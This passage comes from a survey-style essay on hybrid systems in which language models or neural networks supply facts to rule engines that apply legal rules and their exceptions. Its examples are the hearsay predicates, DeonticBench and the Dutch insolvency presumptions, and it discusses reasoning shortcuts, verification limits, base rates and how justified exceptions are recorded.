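Knoks and Slavkovik also argue for reason theories. They recommend systems that can explain a final verdict by the reasons that contributed to it. GRACE can do this when a priority settles the case. For example, it can explain that the assistant reported the risk because harm was foreseeable and that this reason outranks privacy. Knoks and Slavkovik hold that only a substantive moral theory, such as one based on consequences or on respect for persons, can explain why foreseeable harm is a reason at all. An adviser's correction to GRACE names the fact and the action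 but doesn't explain why the fact is a reason for the action. The moral module therefore lacks the information to determine that the risk of harm bears on a patient's wish to be left alone but not on a wish to be called Sam.

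## Language models that find the facts for a rule engine, 2025–2026

Jahn and colleagues left open how GRACE would derive a fact such as `foreseeable_harm` from a patient's message. Other researchers have built and tested this step with language models. In the usual design, people write the rules and their exceptions in a formal language, using predicates, which are statements with blanks to fill in, such as "X is a vehicle". A language model reads a description of the case and decides whether each predicate is true of it. The rule engine then applies the rules to the model's answers.

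At the park gate, the language model would recognize the call about the collapsed man as the fact `emergency`, and the rule engine would let the white van in. Split Up needed a separately trained network for each of its 20 discretionary inferences, but one language model can handle any predicate that someone can describe in a sentence.

In another design, the model also translates the text of the by-law into rules. When the model only supplies facts and misses an emergency, the engine wrongly bars one van, and anyone can check the facts against the record of the call. But if the model leaves out the exception when translating the by-law, the engine bars every ambulance, and only a reader who knows the by-law would notice. Some systems translate the law again for each case, so two drivers could face different versions of the same rule.

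### Hearsay in five predicates

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that somebody introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, broke this definition into five predicates:

`hearsay(s) ← statement(s), out_of_court(s), asserts(s, a), introduced_for(s, l), proves_truth(s, l)`

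Here s is the statement, a is what it asserts and l is the issue in dispute. The test cases come from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models. In one of them, a police officer asks Martin at the scene whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The system handles the case in three steps:

1. The model picks out the issue (whether Martin punched James), the statement (the smile and nod) and the assertion (that Martin punched James).
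2. It decides on each predicate and gives a reason. The nod counts as a statement because Martin meant it as an answer. He made it at the scene and not in court, it asserts that he threw the punch, it bears on the issue, and it helps to prove the issue only if it is true.
3. A logic solver finds that all five predicates hold and derives that the nod is hearsay.

If a lawyer instead wants to prove that Arthur knew English, and the evidence is that he told Bill in English that he suspected Mary of robbing a bank, the last predicate is false because it doesn't matter whether Mary robbed the bank.

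A model looking for signs that a condition holds may find them too easily. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore added "complementary predicates", which require the model to judge both a condition and its opposite, such as `out_of_court` and `in_court`. The table shows the effect on the results of OpenAI's o1. Its counts are calculated from the published scores and the number of hearsay cases in the test set (41 of 94).

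| Method, all with o1 | Cases right, of 94 | Hearsay missed, of 41 | Other evidence called hearsay, of 53 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few solved examples | 74 | 16 | 4 | 0.714 |
| Three steps, plain predicates | 73 | 3 | 18 | 0.784 |
| Three steps, complementary predicates | 88 | 2 | 4 | 0.929 |
| One prompt with the definitions, no solver | 79 | 3 | 12 | 0.835 |

Breaking up the rule made o1 find nearly all the hearsay, but it also made o1 wrongly label other statements as hearsay. The complementary predicates removed most of those errors. The solver's contribution is harder to judge, because the version without it also put all the steps into one prompt. Working step by step may explain the difference, since o1 would rarely make a mistake in checking whether five conditions are all true.

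For the smaller o3-mini, Sadowski and Chudziak report an F1 score of 0.867, up from 0.74 with solved examples. This doesn't fit their other figures. F1 combines precision P (the share of cases called hearsay that really are) with recall R (the share of real hearsay found):

`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

The published precision of 0.821 and recall of 0.780 give an F1 score of 0.80. The accuracy figures imply that o3-mini got 78 cases right instead of 75, a small gain. The other four models had lower F1 scores with the full method than with solved examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found every case of hearsay but also called 35 of the 53 other cases hearsay.

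The rule in this experiment leaves out the exceptions in the real one. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it against them, so Martin's nod is not hearsay if a prosecutor uses it to convict him. An engine could handle this with one more condition, `not opposing_party_statement`, but the model would then have to find out who is offering the evidence against whom. The LegalBench description of Martin's case doesn't include this information, so an engine that uses negation as failure would still conclude that the nod is hearsay.

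### When the written rule does not settle the case

A follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), tested the method with eleven models on hearsay and two new tasks. One was deciding whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a task. The other was deciding whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. Overall, the method did significantly better than giving the models solved examples.

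The clinical task shows how little a rule can contribute. Its rule amounts to

`entailed ← follows_from_criteria`

so the model answers the whole question and the engine copies the answer. If the criteria exclude people with claustrophobia, the model has to see that this covers "irrational fear of confined spaces". Any gain on this task must come from the way the prompts divide the work or describe the predicate.

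Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that the method suits a task only if a formula over facts in the text fully determines the answer. They tested this on the diagnosis of respiratory infections, which does not meet that condition. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but several illnesses share the same symptoms, and the most likely one depends on how common each pattern is. The method's F1 score was 0.145, compared with 0.979 with solved examples and no rules.

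A norm with unwritten exceptions fails the condition too, so the method could not settle the case of Fuller's military truck.

### Presumptions in Dutch insolvency law

Legal presumptions are default rules about facts. Suppose a director sells the company car to himself a few months before the company goes bankrupt, and sets the price off against a loan he says he made to it. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets the insolvency practitioner undo such a deal if it was voluntary, harmed the creditors, and both sides knew or should have known that it would. For certain kinds of transaction in the year before a bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless somebody rebuts it. In simplified form:

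`knew ← within_one_year, listed_transaction, not rebutted`

In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote these rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for statutes, with advice from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models supplied the dates and the yes-or-no answers. For the open-textured conditions, the models could also use similar cases from a collection of 846 Dutch judgments.

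On ten court cases, GPT-5.5 led to the correct verdict seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash also led to seven correct verdicts at best, and a Mistral model to six. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. The models did fairly well on whether a deal was voluntary and whether it harmed creditors. They did badly on knowledge, where about five out of six of the conditions GPT-5.5 affirmed were wrong. Giving the models five or ten earlier judgments did not clearly change their scores. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions.

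In one of the failures, the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009, but Mistral's explanation put them within a year of each other and relied on the presumption. The engine compared the dates and correctly did not apply the presumption. It still wrongly concluded that the deal must stand, because all three models had found no direct proof that the debtor knew. The court had accepted the debtor's knowledge because the other side had not disputed it sufficiently. Boven and colleagues note that this fact about the lawsuit is hard to infer from the description the models received.

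They also point out that most of the ten cases come from a journal that publishes legally interesting judgments. Parties usually settle routine cases without going to court, so the system might do better on ordinary transactions.

### Learning the exceptions from the same cases

In these systems, people write all the exceptions. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, by Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues, instead combines a neural reader with ABALearn, which learns readable rules and exceptions from decided cases. ABA stands for assumption-based argumentation, in which a rule may rest on an assumption that other rules can attack. Such an assumption works much like `not exception`.

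Their small example starts from the rule that people are innocent unless they are guilty. Alex has testified against Mary, Carol has testified against John, and Alex is a liar. The program learns that Mary is innocent and John is not. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It records the bare fact `guilty(john)`.
2. It generalises this to `guilty(X) ← witness_against(X, Y)`, which now wrongly convicts Mary.
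3. It adds an assumption, `guilty(X) ← witness_against(X, Y), not exception(Y)`, and records `exception(alex)`.
4. It generalises again, to `exception(Y) ← liar(Y)`.

The result is an exception that anybody can read, and the program found it only because the data recorded that Alex lies.

The main experiments used the two sets of cases on which Steging and colleagues had tested neural networks, one about Bench-Capon's hospital benefit and the other about the Dutch duty to repair damage. A language model turned each row of features into a story, such as one about a faulty kettle that burns its owner. The group trained Legal-BERT, an older and much smaller language model for legal text, on 3,000 cases to recover the features from the stories. ABALearn learned rules from another 1,000 cases.

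Vasileiadis and colleagues report F1 scores instead of accuracy. On the duty to repair, the simplest reader scored 0.59 on outcomes. Training the whole reader raised this by 33%, and using a separate reader for each feature added another 3.5%, which makes about 0.81 if both gains are relative. ABALearn scored much higher when it received the true features, so most of the loss came from reading the stories. On both sets of cases, a Legal-BERT classifier fully trained to predict outcomes directly did somewhat better than the pipeline.

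With the names written out, one of the learned rules reads

`duty ← damage, imputable_by_common_opinion, violates_unwritten_law, not exception_1`

A lawyer could follow this rule, but the program learned at least 29 such exceptions. One has eight conditions and covers only four of the 1,024 possible cases, so it looks more like a patch for a few training examples than a legal principle. Another published pair of rules makes *causing* the damage an exception to the duty to repair it, which a reader can see is the opposite of what the Code requires. The group found that the language model's errors in extracting facts made the rules longer and less coherent, because ABALearn added exceptions to account for the wrong facts.

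### Translating rules into logic

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, used a small model, Mistral 7B, to translate the 443 rules in the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand into logical formulas. The model labels each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition before writing its formula. A fixed program then converts each formula into a constraint for checking the institute's records.

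The model labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly, but mislabelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same policies did slightly better. On leases, the model almost completely failed to recognise permissions, with an F1 score of 0.038. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of duty. Park and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to words like "must" in GPT-4o. The error is more serious in a translated rule, because the checker would report every tenant who didn't use the right.

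PolicyKG also records when one rule overrides another, for example when a registrar may waive a course prerequisite in cases of hardship. It found 12 such relations and stored each as a note attached to the rules. It does not reason with these notes, so the checker will report that a student with a valid waiver broke the prerequisite rule unless another program reads the note. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave that program to future work.

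Translation also requires choosing a logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compares four logics on 103 short arguments, many from medical ethics. In one argument, a patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. Respect for autonomy is normally a reason not to treat, but the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision, so that reason no longer applies and the doctor ought to treat.

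A language model translated each argument into logical formulas, and a theorem prover tried to derive the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the argument and tried again, up to three times. GPT-4o with a modal logic called KD did best, succeeding in 77.67% of cases. In KD, whatever is obligatory is automatically permitted, while first-order logic requires an added premise for this. First-order logic did worst overall but best on everyday arguments without norms. The models wrote more formulas with syntax errors in the two logics designed for conditional duties.

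The prover checks that the premises are consistent and that the conclusion follows from them, but no step checks whether a premise the model has added is acceptable. To complete the argument about the patient, GPT-4o added a premise that one ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment has lapsed. This premise is very close to the conclusion. Farjami and colleagues therefore measured how easily a model can produce a valid argument in each logic, not whether it can recognise a real exception.

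### DeonticBench

The largest test of translation is Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*. It has 6,232 tasks on American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, with housing making up 85% of the total. A model can answer directly or write a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, which Prolog then runs. Exceptions appear in these programs as negation as failure. In one tax case, a simplified version of the rule is

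`dependent ← qualifying_child, not married_joint_return`

The benchmark includes a reference program for every task. OpenAI's o3 generated the programs, and the team kept those that ran without errors and gave the right answer, but people checked only a sample. A program that gives the right answer can still contain a wrong rule. In one immigration case, a guarantor had posted a bond promising that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked. The person did not appear, and the guarantor argued unsuccessfully that a notice had lacked a time and place. In the published program, the breach counts as substantial only if the guarantor made this argument, so a guarantor who said nothing would have committed no substantial breach. The program still dismisses the appeal because another condition fails. The mistake goes undetected because each program runs on only one case.

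The main results come from smaller sets of hard cases. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt with Prolog, and found different causes in each field:

- In housing law, the models chose or misread the wrong rule in at least 93% of the failures. This was also the most common error in immigration appeals.
- In tax calculations, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status (42% to 52%).
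- In baggage fees, most errors were numerical (75% to 100%).

A rule engine with correct, handwritten rules would remove the first kind of error and much of the third, but it would not reduce errors caused by wrong facts.

### With and without the engine

DeonticBench can also be used to compare direct answers with Prolog programs. The table shows the best score among eleven models on the hard cases. Tax calculations and baggage fees are scored by accuracy. The other tasks are scored by the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, and random guessing would score about 50.

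| Task | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a tax bill | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Calculate baggage fees | 47.0 | 95.5 |
| Decide whether a claim about tax law is correct | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer a question on housing law | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The comparison is biased against Prolog, because the team looked for hard cases among those where at least one Prolog attempt by o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. The small differences may therefore mean nothing, especially as most of the scores have margins of error above ten points, but the advantage on baggage fees is far too large to be explained by the bias or the margins of error.

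One of the baggage cases shows why a program helps. Linda flies business class with four heavy checked bags, two of which travel free. A free bag may weigh more than a paid one before a surcharge applies, so her total depends on which two she counts as free. The program tries every pair and finds the lowest total, $1,166 including her ticket, while a model answering directly has to do the same search in words.

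Solved examples raised o3's accuracy with Prolog on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%. All these cases use the same airline policy, so an example presumably already contained the fee rules in Prolog, and o3 mostly had to replace the passenger's facts. This is close to the design in which people write the rules and the model fills in the predicates. On tax calculations, examples lowered o3's accuracy from 44.4% to 15.2%, perhaps because each case draws on different sections of the tax code.

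An engine thus seems most useful when the rules are already correct, they settle the outcome, and applying them takes a calculation or a search. A strong model alone may do as well when the rule is short and the hard part is a single judgement. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the law that precedent prescribed every time without an engine. The hearsay results partly contradict this, because the rule is short and o1 still improved a great deal, but better prompts may account for much of the improvement.

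These comparisons also use older models. Those in DeonticBench date from early 2026 at the latest, and o1 is from 2024. Boven and colleagues used newer models but did not test them without the engine, so their results don't show how much the engine helped GPT-5.5. A council choosing between the two designs could give the same model the by-law and a set of past cases, with and without the engine, and compare the mistakes.

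## What can be explained and verified in a hybrid

A system's mistakes on past cases give an estimate of how often it will be wrong. With a rule engine, it is also possible to prove that some mistakes can never happen. The council could prove, for example, that its engine never lifts the ban on a vehicle unless `exception` holds. This proof would cover every possible vehicle, including kinds nobody has built yet.

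The proof can establish only that the decision is correct if the rules and the detector's output are correct. It does not show that the barrier opens only in emergencies, because `exception` holds whenever the detector's score is high enough. Jahn and colleagues state that GRACE's explicit rules support formal verification and that its guard can enforce statistical guarantees, but the same condition applies to both. GRACE's derivations start from facts that a learned component finds in messages, and a statistical guarantee about that component holds only for messages like those used to measure its errors.

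### How small errors add up

Sadowski and Chudziak's hearsay rule has five conditions, and a language model has to judge each of them. Suppose it judges each one correctly in 98% of cases. If the errors never coincide, 5 × 2% = 10% of cases contain one. If the errors are independent, the share is

`1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096`

or 9.6%. If they all fall on the same difficult cases, it is only 2%.

The rule applies only when all five conditions hold, so a single error is enough to miss real hearsay. If the model misjudges each condition 2% of the time and the errors are independent, the system misses 9.6% of real hearsay. A statement that fails exactly one condition counts as hearsay only if the model misjudges that condition and no other, which happens in 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 1.8% of cases. A rule with many conditions therefore fails to apply where it should far more often than it applies where it shouldn't.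 If the rule is a written exception, most errors deny the exception to people who deserve it. To miss fewer than 1% of them, the model would have to judge each condition correctly about 99.8% of the time.

### When exceptions are rare

Suppose 10,000 vehicles come to the park gate and 100 of them are emergencies. The detector finds 90% of the emergencies and wrongly excuses 5% of the other vehicles. The last column shows what would change if that 5% were 0.1%.

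| | 5% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies admitted | 90 | 90 |
| Emergencies barred | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary vehicles admitted | 495 | 10 |
| Exceptions granted | 585 | 100 |
| Share of exceptions that are justified | 15% | 90% |

The first detector finds most emergencies, but about five out of six exceptions it reports are mistakes, because ordinary vehicles outnumber emergencies 99 to 1. The engine's derivation is valid in all 585 cases. The detector classifies 95% of the vehicles correctly, while a barrier that never opened would be right 99% of the time.

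The first detector may still be worth having. If barring an emergency is 99 times as bad as admitting a stray car, a closed barrier causes 100 × 99 = 9,900 units of harm, the first detector causes 10 × 99 + 495 = 1,485, and the second causes 1,000. But if the two mistakes are equally bad, the first detector causes about five times as much harm as the closed barrier (505 units against 100), and only the second is an improvement.

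Demonstrating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% also takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 ordinary cases in a row without a false alarm, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The hearsay test had only 53 statements that were not hearsay, and the Dutch insolvency test had only ten cases in total.

### Why a proof about the network is hard

To verify a program, someone first states formally what it should do. For neural networks, the usual example is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer:

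`for every x′ within distance ε of x: label(x′) = label(x)`

Here x might be an image of the white van and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel. Verification software translates the network into a logical formula and searches for an x′ that breaks the requirement. If none exists, no change within that limit can alter the image's label.

A detector can be robust and still be wrong. A network that labels every vehicle "ordinary" is perfectly robust, but a system that relies on it would bar every ambulance. A useful detector also cannot be robust everywhere, because a tiny change to an input near its threshold can flip the answer, as happened with Licato's mini-mopeds.

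The council would rather have a proof that the detector outputs "exceptional" exactly when a case is exceptional. Such a proof requires a formula that defines the exceptional cases, and anyone who had that formula could write it into the rule engine and would not need the detector.

One way around this is to state the requirement in terms of concepts, for example that a car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that another trained network then has to determine what counts as a "pedestrian". The proof applies only to what that network recognises as a pedestrian, so if the network confuses pedestrians with something else, the car can pass verification and still be dangerous.

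Small networks with yes-or-no inputs are an exception, because someone can test every possible input. The ten features of the Dutch duty to repair damage give only 1,024 cases, and the Civil Code determines the right answer for each. A camera image has far too many possible values to test them all.

### Right decisions from wrong facts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can learn the wrong facts even when the rules turn its output into the right decisions. A network has learned a "reasoning shortcut" when it satisfies the rules and fits the training data with the wrong concepts. Shortcuts arise when builders train the network through the rules, on examples labelled only with the final decision. Builders often train this way because labelling every fact in every image is expensive.

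Take a self-driving car with two rules:

`stop ← pedestrian`
`stop ← red_light`

The training images carry the label "stop" or "go". A network that reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light, always leads to the right decision. Now somebody reuses the network in an ambulance and adds an exception to the second rule:

`stop ← red_light, not emergency`

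An ambulance is on an emergency call when a pedestrian steps into the road. The network reports a red light, the exception applies, and the ambulance drives on. The written exception is reasonable, and the engine applies it correctly.

The main theorem counts how many ways of misreading the facts would go unnoticed. Let g be the true facts in an image, α(g) the facts the network reports, and β the decision that follows from a set of facts. The network fits the training data perfectly whenever

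`β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data`

and the theorem counts the functions α that meet this condition. It assumes that the true facts determine the decision and that anyone could in principle read them off the image.

The car example has four combinations of facts. With neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the network must output neither. In each of the other three combinations, it can output any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same kind would not help, because the training data already contain all four combinations.

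It would help to train on cases where the exception applies. Suppose the training data also include emergency drives, in which only a pedestrian requires a stop, and the engine knows which drives these are. A red light without a pedestrian now means "stop" on ordinary drives and "go" on emergency drives, so the network must report it correctly. When there is a pedestrian, the network must report the pedestrian, but it can still report the light correctly or incorrectly. A few emergency drives therefore leave only 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 functions, all of which get pedestrians right, whereas ordinary drives alone cannot guarantee this, however many there are.

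The experiments confirm that networks learn shortcuts. In one, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair. Of the models that fitted the data almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut. When the network had to process each digit separately, none learned one. But processing the digits separately was not enough to prevent shortcuts when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs. One hybrid then had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for sums and 0.2 for digits.

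Another test used real driving scenes, each described by 21 concepts. Without labels for the concepts, a hybrid called DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on driving decisions and 39.4 on concepts. With labels, it scored 68.2 and 60.5. A network trained only on the concept labels reached 60.3, so about 60 seems to be the most this kind of network could achieve on these images. DeepProbLog's concept score was about 20 points below that when it had to learn the concepts from the decisions alone.

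More recent remedies try to reduce the labelling. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give the network a few labelled images and make it classify new ones by their similarity to these. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's score for recognising digits rose from 4% to 96%. On the driving scenes, 126 annotated images raised its concept score only from 8% to 16%. (The two groups evidently compute this score differently, since DeepProbLog without concept labels scored 39.4 in the earlier study.)

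Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, instead check beforehand whether the rules allow a shortcut. In their smallest example, a network must match four kinds of image to the digits 0 to 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. Eight matchings satisfy these rules. Labelling the second image as 1 leaves two of them, and labelling the first as well leaves one. (The paper gives four instead of two, which is the count if different images may share a digit.) Their program finds the alternatives and adds constraints until only the intended matching is left. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules.

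*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can also satisfy a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports an emergency satisfies the rule "if there is an emergency, open the barrier".

These problems can arise when a detector learns facts from the guards' decisions. A siren detector trained on recordings labelled "siren" or "no siren" largely avoids them. For language models that judge a predicate from its description, the risk lies between these two cases. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues expect models trained on huge amounts of text and images to distinguish many basic concepts, but they cite studies in which such models misidentified simple visual ones. They also note that shortcuts do no harm if the rules and the kinds of case never change and nobody relies on the explanation. A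 system that keeps acquiring exceptions does not meet the first condition.

### Where the explanation stops

Shortcuts also affect explanations. If a car confuses pedestrians with red lights, its explanation for stopping will cite a red light when there was only a person in the road. Unlike Split Up's explanations, this one comes from the derivation that produced the decision, and it reports that derivation accurately. But it misdescribes the street, so the system lacks a sound rationale even though its log is complete.

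How much of a decision people can follow depends on the detector's role:

| Role of the detector | Last step that people can read | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact recognition | The network reported `siren_on` | Listen to the recording |
| Direct judgement | The case scored 0.93 | Judge the whole case themselves |
| Exception learning, written rule | The rule and the facts that triggered it | Read the rule and try it on other cases |
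| Exception learning, network weights | The decision | Test the network on constructed cases |

In the first row, nothing explains why the network reported a siren, but this seldom matters because a driver who disputes the report can use other evidence. In the second row, a driver has nothing specific to dispute. Extracting rules from the weights could improve the last row, though extracted rules rarely match the network exactly.

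### Facts that nobody has checked

An error rate applies only to cases like those in the test. If the siren detector was trained only on local ambulances, its test results are a poor guide to whether it will recognize a foreign ambulance with a different siren. Its score may not reveal the problem, because networks often give high scores to concepts they have learned badly. Further training can spread an existing confusion. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that already confuses pedestrians with red lights and then has to learn stop signs. Because all three require a stop, the network may merge stop signs with the other two.

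People also adapt to the detector. Once drivers know that a siren opens the barrier, some may buy one. Suppose 100 of the ordinary drivers do, and the better of the two detectors excuses 90 of them. It now grants about 190 exceptions, of which 90 are justified, so the share of justified exceptions falls from 90% to 47%. The detector identifies the sirens correctly, but the written exception relies on a sign of an emergency that is easy to fake. A language model that reads the driver's own account is even easier to deceive, because any driver can type "a man has collapsed".

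A defender of hybrids can reply that purely symbolic systems also depend on unverified facts. The British Nationality Act program asked its users for the facts, and a wrong date of birth would have led to a wrong conclusion even if every step of the derivation was valid. A clerk who enters five facts per case and gets each right 98% of the time makes errors in as many cases as a language model with the same accuracy.

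This reply is correct for fact recognition. The conditional guarantee is no weaker than before, and the council only has to find out whether the clerk or the network makes fewer mistakes. But the two may make different kinds of mistakes. A clerk's are mostly scattered, while a network tends to repeat the same mistake in every similar case. A repeated mistake does more damage before anyone notices it, but it is also easier to find and correct.

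The reply fails when the detector directly judges whether a case is exceptional, because no clerk could enter "this case is exceptional" as a fact without deciding the case. A symbolic system with a closed list of exceptions avoids that judgement, but it bars the neighbour who is driving a heart attack victim to hospital, which is not on the list.

### Remedies

One remedy is to make the network base its decisions on named concepts that people can check. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, measured the effect on performance. Their network, based on the older language model BERT, used an insurance company's descriptions of car accidents to classify the insured driver as liable, not liable or partly liable. An expert defined eight concepts, such as "the claimant took no defensive action", and specified whether each counted for or against each verdict.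 The network scored each concept by how closely any sentence in the description resembled labelled examples of it.

The restricted network classified 60.8% of the accidents correctly, compared with 68.7% for an unrestricted network. On a second dataset, of beer reviews, it scored 77.4% against 84.2%. Kenny and Shah report a "7.34%" drop, which is the average of the two losses in percentage points. The network picked the right concept for a labelled sentence 45.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The two firms that labelled the sentences agreed on at most 61.2%, which Kenny and Shah treat as a realistic ceiling. Other versions of the network, which read each sentence in context, judged liability better (up to 66.3%) but picked the right concept less than 21% of the time, so a network can use a concept's label while responding to something else.

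Four of the eight concepts were also close to verdicts, such as "the insured vehicle is liable". Explaining that the driver is liable because the driver's vehicle is liable does not help anyone contest the verdict. Even so, people who used the system worked faster than people without AI assistance, and their confidence was more appropriate.

A second remedy is abstention, in which the detector leaves uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the detector is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains five to ten networks to make the same decisions using concepts that differ as much as possible. If one network reports a red light where another reports a pedestrian, the rules and data do not determine which is right, and a person can label that image. In experiments, choosing images this way made better use of people's time than choosing those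 on which a single network was least confident. Even when the networks agree, they may be wrong, because they could all have learned the same shortcut.

Human review also corrects only the cases that reach a reviewer. Staff who checked all 585 exceptions granted by the first park detector would look at about 6% of the traffic and could catch all 495 unjustified ones. They would not see the ten emergencies that the detector misclassified as ordinary vehicles. To find those, they would also have to review refusals or let drivers request a review, and there is little time for either in an emergency.

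A third remedy allows exceptions only in the safer direction. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a robot guide dog. Its user tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but it refuses because a car is running the red light. A detector for such cases only has to add a prohibition:

`forbidden(forward) ← red_light`
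`forbidden(forward) ← danger_detected`

The detector's output never appears behind a `not`, so it can't override the first rule. One can therefore prove that the dog never goes forward when `red_light` holds, however badly the danger detector performs. At worst, the detector makes the dog stand still without reason. This is the only remedy here whose guarantee doesn't depend on the detector, though the guarantee still depends on recognising red lights.

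It does not cover exceptions that permit something riskier. In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. In the park example, neither option is safer, since barring an ambulance and admitting a joyrider can both hurt people. The therapy assistant has no safer option either, because it can do harm both by reporting and by keeping silent.

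The fourth remedy is to turn recurring exceptions into written rules, as GRACE does with its adviser's corrections. People can test a written rule on past cases before it takes effect to see which decisions it would have changed. The correction may rest on incomplete information, however. Jahn and colleagues note that the adviser usually doesn't see the whole situation and may have different information from the agent.

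Writing down the common exceptions also makes the detector's own exceptions less trustworthy. Suppose a new rule covers 80 of the 100 emergencies at the park, and the detector has to find the other 20 among the remaining vehicles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it grants 18 justified exceptions and about 10 unjustified ones, so the justified share falls from 90% to 64%. At a rate of 5%, the share falls from 15% to under 4%. The system as a whole has improved, but a threshold chosen before the new rule may no longer be suitable. The remaining emergencies are probably also the unusual ones, and so harder to recognise.

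### Recording justified exceptions

The council could instead remove the barrier, let drivers judge for themselves and examine their reasons afterwards. Slavkovik and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring system. They warn against making violations physically impossible just because technology allows it, since people sometimes have good reason to break a norm.

Their system first works out which norms apply to an event, taking written exceptions into account. If nobody has broken an applicable norm, it records the event as `compliant`. Otherwise it records a breach, and waives the penalty if all of the following hold:

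- The person who broke the norm offers a justification.
- The justification is relevant, fits the recorded account, and no reliable evidence contradicts it.
- The enforcement policy allows a waiver in such circumstances.

The status is then `breached_waived`. Under a default rule, the ambulance would have broken no rule and might leave no record. Here the norm stays in force, and anyone can count how often the authorities excused a breach and for what reasons. If new evidence later changes the classification, the system records the change instead of overwriting the old classification.

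Evidence created after the driver reached the gate, such as hospital records, can expose a false claim, which limits the benefit of buying a siren. However, the minimum standard does not require supporting evidence. This protects an honest driver who has no proof, but it also allows a waiver for a false claim that meets the other conditions and that no evidence contradicts. Later review is also unsuitable where a single wrong exception does irreversible harm.

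Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish justified exceptions from three other kinds of intentional violation. A driver who speeds to save time pays the fine. Someone who openly breaks a norm in protest also accepts the penalty, but the system records the protest for people who review the norms. Someone who breaks a norm to show off is penalized too, but has no influence on that review. Justified exceptions do not trigger a review either, because Slavkovik and colleagues treat them as leaving the norm unchanged. This seems a missed opportunity, since a thousand waivers for ambulances would be good evidence that the by-law needs a written exception, and the records would make them easy to count.

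The paper describes a design and reports no experiment. It assumes that the institution never errs in judging a justification, and leaves appeals to future work. A learned component that assessed justifications would bring back the problems of direct judgement, but the base rates would be different because the monitor only has to judge people who have already broken a norm.

The monitor also checks for only one of the detector's two kinds of mistake. If an ambulance driver obeys the sign and takes the long way round the park, the system finds no breach, records the event as `compliant` and closes the case without recording the delay to the patient.
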